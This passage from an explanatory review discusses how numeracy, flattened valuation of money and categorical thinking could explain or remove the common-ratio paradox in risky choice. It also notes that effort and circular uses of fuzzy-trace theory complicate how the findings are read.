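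The findings could also be reconciled if some people flatten amounts, meaning they feel less difference between prizes than there is. Under the 1992 weights, a person who takes money at face value finds an 80% chance of $4,000 worth $2,430 and chooses the certain $3,000. The same person values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $1,043 and a 25% chance of $3,000 at $872, so they switch to the bigger prize and show the paradox. Someone with the same weights who feels that $4,000 is only 10% better than $3,000 values the 20% chance at about $861. They take the safer option both times, so their less accurate use of money removes the paradox. This requires strong flattening, and even stronger flattening if less numerate people also distort probabilities more.

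Categories can have the same effect. A person who thinks of both prizes as "a lot of money" will choose the better chance each time and show no paradox. A person who thinks of 20% and 25% as "a small chance" will choose the bigger prize in the second problem and may well show the paradox. Categories can therefore weaken or strengthen a pattern, depending on which numbers a person puts into them.

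### Skill, effort and understanding

Numerate people differ from others in more than their use of numbers. In *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation*, they looked slightly more at the option with the higher expected value and needed more evidence before they chose, so a difference that seems to come from skill may come from effort. Millroth and colleagues found no difference in response times between their numeracy groups, and the least numerate chose too consistently to have been guessing, but people can spend the same time on a problem without thinking equally hard or understanding it equally well. Comparisons between ages are also hard to interpret, because age groups can differ in numeracy. When Levin and colleagues tested 176 children aged 8 to 17 and 98 of their parents, numeracy helped to explain the differences between ages.

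None of these studies observed which category a person used, so researchers can apply the same theory in opposite ways. Reyna and colleagues use fuzzy-trace theory to argue that highly numerate accountants rely on gist. Millroth and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that the least numerate people rely on gist while the more numerate make better use of the exact numbers. In both cases, the evidence that people relied on gist is the pattern of choices that gist is supposed to explain.
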